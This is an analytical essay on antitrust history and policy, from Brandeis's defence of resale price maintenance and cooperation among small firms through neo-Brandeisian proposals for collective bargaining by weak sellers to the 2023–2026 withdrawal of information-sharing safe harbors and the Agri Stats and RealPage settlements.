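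Bork was milder about the outcome. He could not see why the Board would try to rig the market with so slight a restraint, and he accepted that a court could treat the overnight freeze as ancillary to the public auction. But he objected to the reasoning because a later judge could use it to approve an agreement that only made sellers more secure.

Bork thought this happened in *Appalachian Coals*. He reasoned that a group with no power over the market price could always sell everything at that price, so the producers' plan for dividing orders when some coal went unsold made sense only as a quota. He also pointed out that producers in competing districts planned their own agencies, which would have made a joint cut in output more effective. He thought the distress coal showed that the industry had too many mines, and that the losses should continue until some of them closed. This is persuasive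 as an account of prices, but it ignores what happens to the miners in the meantime.

If only consumers count, Brandeis's program fails almost by definition. In an article on what Congress had intended, Bork listed the grain decision among those that served values other than consumer welfare. Scholars still dispute whether the Sherman Act allows judges to serve such values.

Bork and McCraw meant different things by the cost to consumers. Suppose 100 people buy a tonic at 81 cents, which just covers its cost, and 90 still buy it when a fair-trade law raises the price to a dollar. The 90 together pay $17.10 more, which goes to the druggists and the manufacturer. The other ten go without it and lose less than $2 between them. Bork later defined consumer welfare so that only the loss from reduced output counted, and he treated payments like the $17.10 as neutral transfers. McCraw, a self-described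 New Deal Democrat who mocked the Chicago School's faith in markets, objected that Brandeis had been indifferent to what shoppers paid.

Bork was closer to Brandeis than to McCraw on resale price maintenance. He criticized the *Dr. Miles* decision because Hughes never asked whether a manufacturer might have a legitimate reason to stop its dealers from competing on price. The Supreme Court took up that question in 2007 and largely agreed with him.

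McCraw called Brandeis the "mouthpiece" of retail druggists, small shoe manufacturers and similar proprietors, and accused him of wanting small retailers to fix consumer prices "in concert with each other". This misdescribes Brandeis's proposal, which was for each manufacturer to set its own price independently, but it is closer to what happened. According to an unsigned article in ProMarket, the price contracts in *Dr. Miles* were part of a campaign by the National Association of Retail Druggists, whose members included 90 percent of American retail pharmacies. If an association of that size promotes a standard contract to every drug maker, the makers are hardly setting their prices independently. Brandeis's legal distinction was sound, but he applied it to a trade in which the retailers had already organized.

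### Shared learning and shared rules

Gerald Berk, a former student of McCraw's, replied that McCraw had exaggerated Brandeis's naivety and ignored his political objections to concentrated power. Berk's book *Louis D. Brandeis and the Making of Regulated Competition* (2009) presents Brandeis's program as a workable way to improve how factories ran. In a review of the book, Mehrotra (2011) writes that Brandeis learned the value of detailed cost accounts from engineers and accountants at the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator.

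Orthodox economists took high fixed costs as a natural fact that required firms to produce in large volume. Suppose a foundry has overhead of $1,000 a week. If it doubles its output from 1,000 castings to 2,000, the overhead on each falls from $1 to 50 cents, so the owner cuts his price to win enough orders to fill the plant. If every foundry does this, a price war follows, and the owners see no way to end it except a cartel or a merger. Brandeis's followers thought that accounts based on volume hid important differences in how firms made things. An owner who knew which castings tied up his machines could specialize in the others, and he would identify them sooner by comparing his figures with other foundries'.

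That is a real answer to McCraw, because it describes how a firm might become more efficient without becoming large. It also explains why Brandeis thought a price-fixing cartel could turn into something more useful. But the evidence for it is thin. Only about 6 percent of industries had adopted a full cost system by 1925, and the printers' reported productivity gains come without a comparison between printers who used the association's worksheets and similar printers who did not. Lower costs also don't necessarily lead to lower prices, as the sugar refiners showed when they used their meetings to raise prices.

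Mehrotra finds Berk's book persuasive overall, but thinks it is fair to question its treatment of populists, progressives and economists as uniform groups. This objection matters more than he suggests, because if some economists already doubted that fixed costs made large scale inevitable, Brandeis's position was less distinctive than Berk makes it seem.

In *American Fair Trade* (2018), Laura Phillips Sawyer focuses more on who made the rules than on productivity. She studies small and medium-sized manufacturers of specialty or branded goods, which sold through shops they did not control. According to Richard John's Jotwell review, their associations worked with the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Federal Trade Commission to influence court decisions and regulations. They wanted rules on retail prices, service guarantees and rebates to large customers. Phillips Sawyer sees this mix of private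 and public rule-making as a lost alternative to an economy run by giant corporations.

Phillips Sawyer shows convincingly that the alternative existed and that many businesses and officials took part in it, but this doesn't settle whether it worked well. In the summary of an earlier paper, she writes that the new system let associations determine prices and allocate markets. Customers would call that a cartel, and the studies of fair-trade prices give them some reason to complain. Her evidence is stronger on how firms obtained their rules than on what buyers got in return. John also notes that she mostly leaves out the New York banks, although their consolidation was the kind of bigness that worried Brandeis most. Druggists who wanted a fixed price for toothpaste didn't need bankers, as the promoters of U.S. Steel had.

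### What the decisions of 1911 and the election of 1912 settled

Phillips Sawyer also disagrees with Martin Sklar, the historian who thought the economy of independent proprietors had ended by 1912. Sklar thought the Supreme Court settled the main antitrust question in 1911 with the rule of reason, leaving politicians to argue only over who should run an economy of large corporations. Sklar's account describes Roosevelt fairly well, since Crane writes that Roosevelt thought the trusts were inevitable.

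Phillips Sawyer considers *Dr. Miles* the more important decision of 1911, because it threatened the way a class of smaller firms did business and drove them into politics. The later record supports her, since the fight over resale prices went on in the states, Congress and the Supreme Court until 2007. Sklar's argument works for oil, steel and tobacco, but neither the Court in 1911 nor the voters in 1912 settled much in retailing and branded goods.

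If small producers were still numerous and politically strong, Brandeis's program was practical, and its results in the 1920s and 1930s are a fair test of it.

### Agreements instead of mergers

Brandeis's claim that lawful agreements would keep small firms from merging has had the least direct testing. The best evidence for it is the merger wave that followed the 1897 and 1898 decisions against cartels, but Lamoreaux's account of overbuilding and price wars explains much of that wave. A better test would compare the number of mergers over time in similar trades with and without lawful agreements. Brandeis never offered such a comparison. Berk reports that commercial printing became more fragmented while the cost system spread, which fits the claim, but printing firms had little to gain from merging anyway.

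Protecting small firms can also push large ones to expand. The Robinson-Patman Act's limits on discounts to chain stores applied only to sales. A grocery chain that bought its own dairy or meat supplier avoided the act, because moving milk from a subsidiary to a shop is not a sale. The ProMarket article attributes this to bad drafting by a lawyer for the wholesale grocers. It also complicates Brandeis's argument. He had warned that a ban on price contracts would push manufacturers into owning shops, but here a law that protected independent shops gave chains a reason to own their suppliers.

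Even if agreements did prevent mergers, Bork's point about the coal mines still applies to any trade with too much capacity. An agreement that keeps twenty mills separate may also keep open five that would otherwise have closed, and customers pay to keep them going. Brandeis could accept that cost if he valued the owners' independence enough, so much of his case depends on what that independence was worth.

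### Independent owners and self-government

In a talk to religious educators in 1922, Brandeis said that the aim of reform was "the making of men and women who shall be free". He thought that responsibility developed people, and that workers should therefore share in running businesses and eventually take full responsibility for them, as in cooperatives. Adelstein, who quotes the talk, treats this aim as the center of Brandeis's thought, with prices and even efficiency secondary. On this view, low prices are part of the problem, because large firms use them to drive out small ones.

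The agreements Brandeis defended served only part of this aim. A price floor might keep a druggist independent, but it gave his clerk no more say in running the shop. Adelstein notes a similar contradiction in Brandeis's enthusiasm for scientific management, Frederick Winslow Taylor's system for organizing factory work, which shifted decisions from workers to managers.

Adelstein also quotes a more directly political argument from the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who wrote in 1942 that even perfectly managed giant companies would change a country's politics. The owners of small and medium-sized firms, together with their families, employees and connections, have more influence on elections than any corporate manager can. When giant companies displace these owners, he argued, a country loses the people for whom private property means something concrete.

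The ProMarket article starts from much the same observation but draws the opposite conclusion. Its author thinks Brandeis had "a serious blind spot" about associations of small firms, because they were so good at politics. *The Invention of Antitrust* (2023) also lists the trade association movement, "dominated by small business", among the period's new interest groups.

The ice trade is the article's most telling example. Oklahoma required anyone who wanted to sell ice to show that the public needed another seller. The National Association of Ice Industries, whose members made 84 percent of the country's commercial ice, had asked for the law. When the Supreme Court struck it down in 1932, Brandeis dissented. He believed that states should be free to experiment, and he could uphold a law without thinking it wise. But a licensing law that existing sellers can use against newcomers denies them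 the independence that Brandeis valued.

The article also gives later examples. Gasoline retailers won bans on self-service pumps, which raised prices by three to five cents in the two states that still had them, according to a study the article cites. Dentists in North Carolina kept cosmetologists from whitening teeth until the Supreme Court intervened.

These cases show that small firms can use their political power against consumers and newcomers, but not that associations are more dangerous than giant companies. Knowing of no study that compares the two, the author relies on court cases about lobbying for anticompetitive laws and about state laws that restrict competition. Associations appear in these cases far more often than dominant firms, but that is a poor measure of influence. Associations are much more numerous, and an agreement among competitors is easier to attack under the Sherman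 Act than the conduct of a single company. A corporation that quietly gets the law it wants may never appear in a case.

A harsher criticism comes from ITIF (2022), a think tank that defends large firms. It argues that Brandeis's policies protected the "local notables" of small towns, and that the regions that most supported laws against chain stores and branch banking also tended to be the most hostile to laws protecting Black Americans and organized labor. This overlap is evidence against assuming that local ownership is democratic in itself, though it does not prove that small ownership caused the hostility, which had much older roots. If one family owns a town's only bank and another its only store, a farmer who needs credit may have less freedom than if he could turn to a distant corporation.

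By the mid-1920s Brandeis blamed the public. He wrote to his friend Felix Frankfurter in 1925 that "the gentle enslavement of our people" was proceeding, and a year later that the consumer was "not only supine, but paralyzed". Adelstein reads these letters as a reluctant admission that Americans had chosen cheap goods over independence in shops, legislatures and courts.

That conclusion is too simple, because purchases reveal little about what kind of economy people want. Suppose a family saves $50 a year by shopping at a chain, but would pay $60 a year to keep the independent shops on its street. The family's own purchases will not save the shops, so it goes to the chain and keeps the $50. If every family does this, the shops close, although every family would have preferred to keep them.

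Votes suggest the opposite, since most states passed fair-trade laws, but they are not a reliable guide to what the public wanted either. Druggists had organized the campaign for the laws, and few of the states held hearings before passing them. Ellis Hawley's history of the New Deal, from which Adelstein draws, quotes the journalist Dorothy Thompson, who wrote in 1938 that Americans had "two souls". One loved the cheap products of mass production, and the other longed for decentralization and sided with the "little man". Her description explains how people could shop at chains and also elect legislators who taxed the chains.

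## Neo-Brandeisian support for collective action by weaker firms and workers

After about 2016, a small group of American scholars, lawyers and journalists revived Brandeis's argument that private economic power threatens democracy. Some of these neo-Brandeisians soon held public office, including Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to January 2025, and Tim Wu, a Columbia law professor who joined President Joe Biden's National Economic Council. When Khan took office, the law professor Eric Posner wrote that the group was more open than traditional antitrust experts to breaking up monopolies. Several members also want the law to let drivers, small shops and other weak sellers act together in ways that most antitrust lawyers would call price-fixing.

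### What the neo-Brandeisians kept and dropped

Neo-Brandeisians reject the consumer welfare standard, the view that antitrust law should stop conduct only if it harms consumers, usually through higher prices, lower output or worse products. Sandeep Vaheesan, legal director of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly advocacy group, dates the standard's rise to the late 1970s. In *The Functional Logic of Antitrust*, he notes that the Supreme Court called the antitrust laws a charter of economic liberty in 1958 and a "consumer welfare prescription" in 1979.

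In *The New Brandeis Movement* (2018), Khan argues that the focus on efficiency and low prices has blinded enforcers to harms to workers, suppliers and independent owners. For example, if two meatpackers merge and pay ranchers less while beef prices stay the same, an official who considers only shoppers will see no harm. Khan wants enforcers to keep markets open and prevent private control over them, rather than replace low prices with another goal, such as more jobs.

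The neo-Brandeisians kept Brandeis's political case against monopoly. Wu borrowed the title of his book *The Curse of Bigness* (2018) from a collection of Brandeis's papers. Khan's review, *The End of Antitrust History Revisited* (2020), quotes Brandeis's claim that private forces affect most people's sense of autonomy more than government does. The neo-Brandeisians also share his view that some industries tend naturally toward monopoly and need public regulation instead of a breakup.

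Neo-Brandeisians did not keep Brandeis's support for resale price maintenance. Daniel Hanley, an analyst at the Open Markets Institute, treats it as a way for suppliers to dominate independent shops. In *State Antimonopoly Enforcement Must Be a Guardian of American Democracy*, an article in The Sling, he praises Maryland for banning it. As an example of the harm, he cites a McDonald's franchisee who complained about the company's price ceilings and was told to pay her employees less. But Brandeis defended price floors, which protect a shop's margin, so the example has little bearing on Brandeis's argument.

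*Louis D. Brandeis and the New Brandeis Movement* criticizes the movement more broadly for ignoring Brandeis's distrust of big government. Khan does want agencies to take over much of antitrust rulemaking from judges. But by 1914 Brandeis had accepted a commission with a vague mandate, so he and Khan differ in degree.

Khan writes in a footnote to her review that opposing monopoly does not always require promoting competition or decentralization. If the aim is to check private power, an agreement among weak sellers might help even though they stop competing with one another.

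### Paul's argument about firms

The law professor Sanjukta Paul developed this idea most fully. Paul (2020), in *Antitrust as Allocator of Coordination Rights*, argues that antitrust law does not simply promote competition. It decides who may coordinate and who must compete. Her main example goes roughly as follows:

1. A trucking firm sets one price for the work of its twenty drivers. Four rival firms of the same size do likewise. Nobody calls this price-fixing.
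2. The twenty drivers leave the firm, sell their services directly to customers and appoint an agent to negotiate one rate for all of them. The market still has five sellers, but a court would now condemn the rate as price-fixing.
3. Customers face the same choice in both cases, so the effect on prices cannot explain the difference.
4. Other areas of law cannot explain it either. Incorporating their agreement would probably not protect the drivers. Property rights do not settle the matter, because neither shareholders nor managers own a corporation's business. And if a firm is just a bundle of contracts, as some economists hold, many of those contracts would be illegal between separate businesses.
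5. Antitrust law therefore makes the choice itself. It permits coordination through ownership and forbids much the same coordination through agreement.

Paul calls this permission the "firm exemption". She concludes that the right to coordinate is a public resource, which the government should allocate for the public good.

Robert Bork had already offered a justification for the difference. He conceded that mergers end rivalry more completely and permanently than cartels do, but he thought a merged firm could also produce more cheaply, while an ordinary price-fixing ring saved nothing. Paul replies that economists dispute how much large firms save, and that the savings are especially doubtful when the product is one person's labor. She adds that even if firms usually save more, this would not justify making the second-best arrangement a crime. If a drivers' association were lawful, it might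 also develop benefits of its own, such as investing together in cleaner trucks.

In the second step of the example, the drivers' agreement removes no competition because they had worked for the same firm and were not competing with one another before. But if the twenty had always worked alone, the same agreement would end the competition among them. Paul could reply that a merger of the twenty would end it too, and that a merged company with a fifth of the market would probably be legal. Brandeis made the same complaint when the Court punished the hardwood mills after sparing U.S. Steel.

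Paul's history is less convincing than her comparison with mergers. She argues that the Chicago School, a group of market-minded scholars that included Bork, hardened the rule against agreements while relaxing the rules for mergers. The claim that it relaxed the merger rules is well supported. On agreements, however, she accepts that courts disfavored them much earlier, and the Supreme Court had already condemned the major oil companies' price-fixing in 1940 and the small grocers' territories in *Topco* in 1972.

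She outlines three possible reforms:

- Congress could let firms below a certain level of assets and revenue cooperate, as it already lets farmers do.
- Courts could accept the prevention of destructive competition as a defense, as they did for the coal producers in 1933.
- The law could treat cartels and firms alike, and condemn a cartel only if it would break up or block a firm of the same size and market share.

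The third is the most consistent and the riskiest. American law allows some very large companies to exist, so the third would legalize some very large cartels unless enforcers also became much stricter with those companies. The first is closest to the view of Brandeis, who wanted permission to cooperate to depend on a firm's size.

Paul took the size threshold from work by Vaheesan and Nathan Schneider, who studies cooperatives. In *Privileging Consolidation and Proscribing Cooperation*, Vaheesan (2020) also criticizes the law for being lenient toward mergers but hostile toward agreements, whether the parties are big or small. He wants workers, professionals and small firms to have more freedom to act together. He also favors cooperatives, which belong to their workers, suppliers or customers rather than to outside investors. Cooperatives fit Brandeis's hopes for working people better than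 a druggists' price floor did, because members can vote on how a cooperative runs.

### Farmers and workers

Congress had already exempted some weak sellers from antitrust law. Section 6 of the Clayton Act (1914) declares that human labor "is not a commodity or article of commerce". It protects labor unions and farm organizations that exist for mutual help, issue no stock and are not run for profit.

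The Supreme Court read the labor provisions narrowly in 1921, when it allowed an injunction against machinists who had organized a boycott of a printing-press maker. Brandeis dissented because he thought Congress had meant to put workers and employers on an equal legal footing in their disputes, and that judges should not decide what limits to place on those disputes. Congress strengthened the protection with the Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932. In 1941 the Court held that a union is exempt from antitrust law if it acts in its own interest and does not combine with businesses or other outside groups, a rule lawyers call the labor exemption.

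Farmers obtained a broader law, because many of their cooperatives issued stock. The Capper-Volstead Act of 1922 lets them process and sell their products together, including at an agreed price, on several conditions:

- The members must produce farm goods themselves.
- The association must operate for their mutual benefit.
- It must either give each member one vote or limit dividends to 8 percent a year.
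- It may not handle more goods from outsiders than from members, by value.

The Secretary of Agriculture can order an association to stop restraining trade if the restraint makes prices unduly high. Brandeis would have recognized much of this, but the act has no size limit, so a cooperative with thousands of members and billions of dollars in sales can use it. The supervision is also weak, since apparently no secretary has ever issued such an order.

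### The lawyers' boycott

These exemptions do not cover people who work for themselves. The leading case involved about a hundred lawyers in Washington, D.C., who earned nearly all their income by defending people too poor to pay. The city paid them $30 an hour in court and $20 an hour for other work. In September 1983 they stopped taking new cases until the city paid more. Within about two weeks the courts were close to breaking down, and the city raised the rate to $35 for all work. The FTC brought a case against the lawyers, although many officials had sympathized with them.

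In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled for the commission. Justice Stevens accepted that better pay might improve the defense of poor people, but he held that this did not make the lawyers' boycott lawful. An appeals court had required proof that the lawyers had market power. Stevens rejected that requirement and compared the per se rule to a speed limit, which applies even to drivers who hurt nobody. Three justices would have required the proof because the boycott was also a political protest.

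Paul regards the decision as the fullest expression of the rule against cooperation by weak sellers. The lawyers faced a single buyer that set their pay by law, and none could have influenced it alone. But the boycott hurt the city's taxpayers and the defendants, who had no part in the dispute. The lawyers could also have lobbied lawfully for a higher rate without refusing work.

### Drivers and other contractors

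Ride-hailing companies such as Uber classify most of their drivers as independent contractors. Drivers who agree on a minimum fare risk an antitrust suit, even though the company sets fares for all of them. In 2015, Seattle passed an ordinance to let drivers bargain collectively. The Justice Department and the FTC opposed it in court, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2018 that the city could not shield the bargaining from antitrust law because the state had neither authorized nor supervised it.

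The FTC changed its approach under Khan. Its September 2022 policy statement mainly addressed the conduct of gig companies. The FTC promised action against misleading claims about pay, unfair contracts and agreements among companies to hold wages down, but it gave drivers no antitrust exemption for their own agreements.

The FTC's statement of January 14, 2025 went further and said that the labor exemption can protect gig workers who organize over pay and conditions. Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter explained that the exemption could apply even if a company classified them as independent contractors. The same day, Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya argued that Congress had passed the antitrust laws to stop trusts and had tried to keep those laws from being used against workers.

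A 2022 appeals court decision supports this reading. Jockeys in Puerto Rico had refused to race for $20 a ride, and the court held that the exemption covered them even though they were contractors, because they were selling their labor and not a product. Critics rely on older cases that support the opposite reading. *Parting Shots*, an essay published by the Federalist Society, argues that the FTC's theory contradicts about a century of authority. A driver who supplies his own car is harder to classify than a jockey, since part of his fare pays for the car.

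In his dissenting statement, Commissioner Andrew Ferguson objected to changing policy days before a new president took office. He became the commission's chairman the following week. The tracker Digital Policy Alert lists the policy statement as adopted and shows no later withdrawal, so it probably remains in effect in 2026. It gives drivers limited protection, because it does not bind courts or private plaintiffs, and the FTC can decline to follow it.

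State law has become more useful to workers who want to bargain collectively. Under Parker immunity, a state can exempt private conduct from federal antitrust law if it clearly adopts a policy of replacing competition and supervises the conduct. Massachusetts voters approved collective bargaining for ride-hailing drivers in November 2024, and California passed a similar law in 2025 that took effect in January 2026. In both states, drivers can remain contractors, but public officials must oversee the bargaining.

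### Franchisees and news publishers

The labor exemption does not normally cover franchisees because they run their own businesses, even if they have little influence over the company whose brand they use. As of 2026, they have no general federal exemption. California gave them a limited role by creating a council of fast-food companies, franchisees and workers that can propose standards for the industry. The industry's minimum wage there rose to $20 an hour in 2024. Hanley would extend the idea to New York's nail salons, where workers breathe toxic chemicals and earn very little. Small salons and their workers would set wages and standards together, and the state would make every salon follow them.

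Such a council could keep a salon that ventilates its rooms from losing customers to one that does not. But it could also repeat the coercion of the Recovery Act codes. If a state lets existing salons write the rules, it has to prevent them from using safety as an excuse to keep out newcomers.

News publishers have asked Congress for an antitrust exemption because they depend on Google and Meta for readers. The Journalism Competition and Preservation Act would let them negotiate together over payment for their work. The 2022 version set size thresholds for both sides, covering publishers with fewer than 1,500 full-time employees and only the largest platforms. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it, but the full Senate never voted on it, and publishers still have no federal exemption in 2026.

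An antitrust exemption would not guarantee that news publishers get paid, because joint bargaining works only if the stronger party needs what the weaker ones sell. When Canada passed a law in 2023 to make platforms pay for news, Google agreed to contribute about 100 million Canadian dollars a year, but Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada.

### Countervailing power and its limits

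The usual objection is that weak sellers can raise prices too. A taxi passenger pays the higher fare whether a rich company or a group of poor drivers sets it. The International Center for Law & Economics warned that the FTC's 2025 statement could harm competition and consumers without really benefiting workers. Hovenkamp (2018), in *Whatever Did Happen to the Antitrust Movement?*, complains more generally that the movement often omits low consumer prices from its goals.

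The best reply draws on countervailing power, a term the economist John Kenneth Galbraith introduced in 1952. If a powerful buyer is holding prices down, sellers who bargain together may raise their income without making the final product scarcer. For example, a cannery might be the only buyer of tomatoes in a valley. It cans them, sells them in a competitive national market, and has $100 per ton left after covering every cost except the tomatoes. The farmers grow more when the cannery pays them a higher price.

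| Price paid to farmers, per ton | Tons sold | Cannery's profit |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | 400 | $24,000 |
| $50 | 500 | $25,000 |
| $60 | 600 | $24,000 |
| $70 | 700 | $21,000 |

If the farmers don't act together, the cannery pays $50 a ton. If they jointly insist on $70, the cannery still makes $30 a ton, so it buys all 700 tons. The farmers earn more, and shoppers get more canned tomatoes. The farmers' extra money comes from the cannery's profit and the additional output.

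The result changes if ten canneries already compete for the crop. They would bid the price up to nearly $100, and farmers who demanded $120 could get it only if shoppers paid more. The result also changes if the farmers agree to grow less. A federal judge in Idaho ruled in 2011 that the Capper-Volstead Act does not protect potato growers who agree to limit planting. That ruling is sensible because smaller harvests hurt buyers even when the growers are poor.

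An official therefore has to know how much power the buyer has, and size is a poor guide to that. A plumber is a small businessman, but a homeowner with a burst pipe has less bargaining power than he does. The druggists of the 1930s were small too, but together they could make manufacturers fix prices. A driver who can switch between two apps has more bargaining power than one who cannot, although both earn the same fare. Judges would have to measure these differences in every trade, or Congress would have to draw crude lines, as the publishers' bill did with its limit on the number of employees.

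The neo-Brandeisian proposals imply that people should be allowed to coordinate if they face a stronger party and have no other practical way to bargain with it. Drivers and publishers need protection from the companies they deal with, whereas Brandeis usually wanted to protect small manufacturers and shopkeepers from larger competitors. When weak sellers combine against a powerful buyer, their gains can come out of its profits, but if they combine to survive against a larger rival, their customers are likely to pay higher prices unless cooperation also lowers the sellers' costs.

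## The withdrawal of information-sharing safe harbors, 2023–2026

The neo-Brandeisians wanted weak sellers to have more freedom to act together, but those who ran the antitrust agencies under President Biden also made some kinds of cooperation riskier. Between February 2023 and December 2024, they withdrew several safe harbors, also called safety zones. These are published conditions under which enforcers say they will not normally challenge conduct. One of those withdrawn covered exchanges of price and wage data, a cautious version of the exchanges among hardwood mills that Brandeis had defended in 1921.

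### The health-care safety zone

The Justice Department and the FTC issued their first joint policy statements on health care in 1993 and a revised set in 1996. One of them, the Justice Department and FTC's *Statement of Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission Enforcement Policy* on price and cost information, dealt with written surveys of what hospitals and other providers charged patients or paid their staff. The agencies promised not to challenge such a survey, "absent extraordinary circumstances", if it met these conditions:

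- A third party managed it, such as a trade association, a consultant, a university, a government agency or a purchaser.
- The data were more than three months old.
- At least five providers contributed to each statistic.
- No provider's data made up more than 25 percent of a statistic, on a weighted basis.
- Recipients could not work out what any particular provider charged or paid.

Suppose five hospitals report their nurses' hourly pay, and the consultant weights the average by the number of nurses. If one hospital employs 400 of the 1,000 nurses, its figure makes up 40 percent of the average, so the survey falls outside the zone even though five hospitals took part.

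A survey outside the zone could still be legal. The agencies would weigh its likely harm to competition against its benefits, though they warned that exchanges of future prices were very likely to fail this test. If a provider asked about a planned survey, they promised to answer within 90 days of receiving the necessary information. This gave providers some of the advance advice that small manufacturers had wanted from the FTC in 1914, although the agencies would say only what they themselves intended to do.

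The flooring manufacturers who won in 1925 had used a similar method, in which a secretary circulated past figures without names. However, the health-care zone did not limit the participants' combined share of the market, so five hospitals that treated every patient in a city could use it.

Companies outside medicine came to rely on these conditions. Faegre Drinker's *FTC Joins DOJ and Withdraws Policy Statements Governing Information Exchanges* (2023) describes the statements as guidance widely used in a variety of industries.

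### Why the agencies withdrew it

In February 2023 the Justice Department withdrew three health-care statements, calling them "overly permissive" on subjects such as information sharing. Jonathan Kanter, who ran its Antitrust Division, said the step was long overdue. The FTC followed in July in a 3–0 vote, when Khan was chair and all the commissioners were Democrats. Both agencies said they would judge exchanges case by case, and neither issued a replacement.

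Kanter's deputy, Doha Mekki (2023), gave the fullest explanation in a speech at a lawyers' conference in Miami. She argued that a third party can make coordination easier, that machine learning and pricing algorithms have made old data more valuable, and that having five contributors does not guarantee that an exchange is harmless. The agencies had written the rules when firms exchanged figures by fax, and she compared keeping them to applying cassette-tape specifications to digital streaming.

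Simple arithmetic illustrates Mekki's point about aggregation. Suppose six equally busy clinics charge an average of $101 for a visit, and a second report shows that the five without an X-ray machine average $100. Six times $101 is $606, and five times $100 is $500, so the clinic with the machine charges $106. Its price can be worked out even though each average has at least five contributors and none accounts for more than 25 percent of the data. A computer can make thousands of such comparisons.

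But the two reports together would have broken the zone's last condition, because a reader could use them to identify one clinic's price. The agencies had never promised to tolerate data that an algorithm could break down into individual prices. The main difficulty was that a clinic could not know what someone else's software might work out, so it might believe it was complying when it was not.

Her objection to the three-month delay is stronger and does not depend on algorithms. A hospital that negotiates its prices once a year is probably still charging what it reported three months ago.

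Mekki also answered the main argument of Brandeis's hardwood dissent, though without mentioning it. She cited the 1921 decision against the 365 mills as evidence that an exchange can be unlawful even among many firms. She then quoted Sonia Sotomayor, who as an appeals judge had considered a case about 14 oil and petrochemical companies that shared pay data. Sotomayor reasoned that larger groups may need such exchanges most, since a handful of firms can coordinate without them. Brandeis had treated the number of mills as a sign that they lacked power. Sotomayor's argument gives good reason to doubt this, though it applies better to 14 companies than to 365.

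### Agri Stats

The federal government sued Agri Stats, an Indiana data company, in September 2023. The complaint, reprinted in the Federal Register notice *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), describes a service for chicken, pork and turkey processors. Agri Stats took figures directly from each processor's accounts, audited them and converted them to common measures, so that a company could not mislead its competitors. A processor had to supply complete data to get any back. The weekly chicken sales reports usually came out on Thursdays with the previous week's prices.

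Agri Stats also sold advice, which a Smithfield executive summed up as "Just raise your price." In 2009 the head of Sanderson Farms told investors he saw no sense in producing more chicken, because Agri Stats data showed nobody else planned to. F. R. Gadd had given the hardwood mills similar warnings about overproduction, but many seem to have ignored him. Agri Stats denied the government's allegations and settled without admitting anything.

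The subscribers were also much stronger than the mills. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case* (2026) puts their combined shares at over 90 percent for chicken, 80 percent for pork and 90 percent for turkey.

| | Hardwood plan, 1919 | Health-care safety zone | Agri Stats, as alleged | Agri Stats settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
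| Participants' market share | About a third | No limit | Over 90% of chicken | No limit |
| Age of data | Up to about two weeks | More than three months | Often under a week | 45 days on average; 90 days for production decisions |
| Individual firms identifiable | Yes | No | Often | No |
| Buyers' access | Could attend meetings | Not required | Refused | Can buy most reports |

The weekly reports were too recent to qualify for the safety zone, so the government did not need to withdraw the zone to sue. Private plaintiffs had sued before the withdrawal, and their lawsuits led Agri Stats to pause its pork and turkey reports in 2019.

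The Justice Department and six states filed the proposed settlement in May 2026. It requires Agri Stats to stop supplying its sales reports and to sell most of its other information to any interested American buyer on reasonable terms. Mondaq's *DOJ Proposes Antitrust Settlement With Data Consultant* reports that a monitor will supervise the company for seven years and that the company will pay the states $350,000. A federal court in Minnesota gave final approval in September (Clough 2026, *DOJ Gets Final OK For Agri Stats Antitrust Settlement*).

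Two of the settlement's terms are surprising after Mekki's speech. Most of the data can be half as old as the safety zone required, although officials had called the zone too permissive. Buyers also get access to the data, which the zone never gave them. Brandeis had counted such access in the hardwood mills' favor. Omeed Assefi, acting head of the Antitrust Division, explained that it is a red flag when companies share information with their closest competitors but consider it too sensitive for the rest of the market.

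The American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns for stricter enforcement, called the settlement a "slap on the wrist" and wanted the business shut down. A critic quoted in Raw Story's *'It's a gut punch'* said it merely brought giant retailers in on the price-fixing. That is an overstatement, because the settlement requires the sales reports to stop. But giving buyers access to the cost data does not guarantee that shoppers pay less, because a grocery chain that uses the data to negotiate a lower price for chicken may keep the saving. The payment is also small compared with the roughly $90 million that direct purchasers of turkey obtained from six producers and Agri Stats by settling private lawsuits (Wood, 2026, *Turkey Buyers Get Final OK For $90M In Price-Fixing Deals*).

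### RealPage

The government's 2024 case against RealPage gives more support to Mekki's view of algorithms. RealPage collected lease information from competing landlords, and its software recommended rents to each of them. Suppose a landlord has several empty apartments and would normally cut the rent from $2,000 to $1,900. The software has figures from nearby buildings where tenants are signing at $2,100, so it recommends holding at $2,000. The landlord never sees another landlord's rent, yet the information has stopped him from cutting his own. Rules about what a recipient can read in a report would not prevent this.

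RealPage agreed in a November 2025 settlement not to use competitors' pricing information when its software makes a recommendation, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026). It may still train the software on private lease data at least a year old. The government took neither RealPage nor Agri Stats to trial, so other companies can use the settlement terms as a guide to what enforcers object to, but they have no final ruling on how old or how anonymous data must be.

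### The 2000 collaboration guidelines

In December 2024, a month before Biden left office, the agencies also withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaborations among competitors, which covered joint production, marketing, purchasing and research. According to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*, the guidelines included a safety zone in which the agencies promised not to challenge a collaboration if it and its participants together held no more than 20 percent of each market it might affect. A second safety zone protected joint research if at least three independent groups could carry out competing research. Neither zone covered agreements that were illegal per se, such as price-fixing.

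Mondaq's *The FTC And DOJ Seek Public Comment On Antitrust Guidance* reports that the agencies said the guidelines did not reflect court decisions since 2000 and relied on outdated methods of analysis. The agencies conceded that parts of the guidelines might still describe the law accurately. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented from the withdrawal.

The complaint that the guidelines were outdated is reasonable for pricing software, which they did not discuss. It is less convincing for two small manufacturers who want to share a laboratory, since advances in computing have not made that more dangerous. The agencies could have corrected the sections on data and kept the rest.

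### Would Brandeis have kept the safe harbors?

Khan and Kanter, the enforcers most closely associated with Brandeis's name, removed protection for exchanges of information. This is only weakly ironic in the case of the health-care safety zone, because the agencies had not made it depend on the things Brandeis stressed in the hardwood case, such as the mills' lack of power and the openness of their reports. They had required old and anonymous data, and the mills' weekly lists of individual sales were neither. Brandeis would also have had trouble defending Agri Stats, whose subscribers had great market power and kept the information from their customers. He had voted against the linseed oil producers, who were just as secretive.

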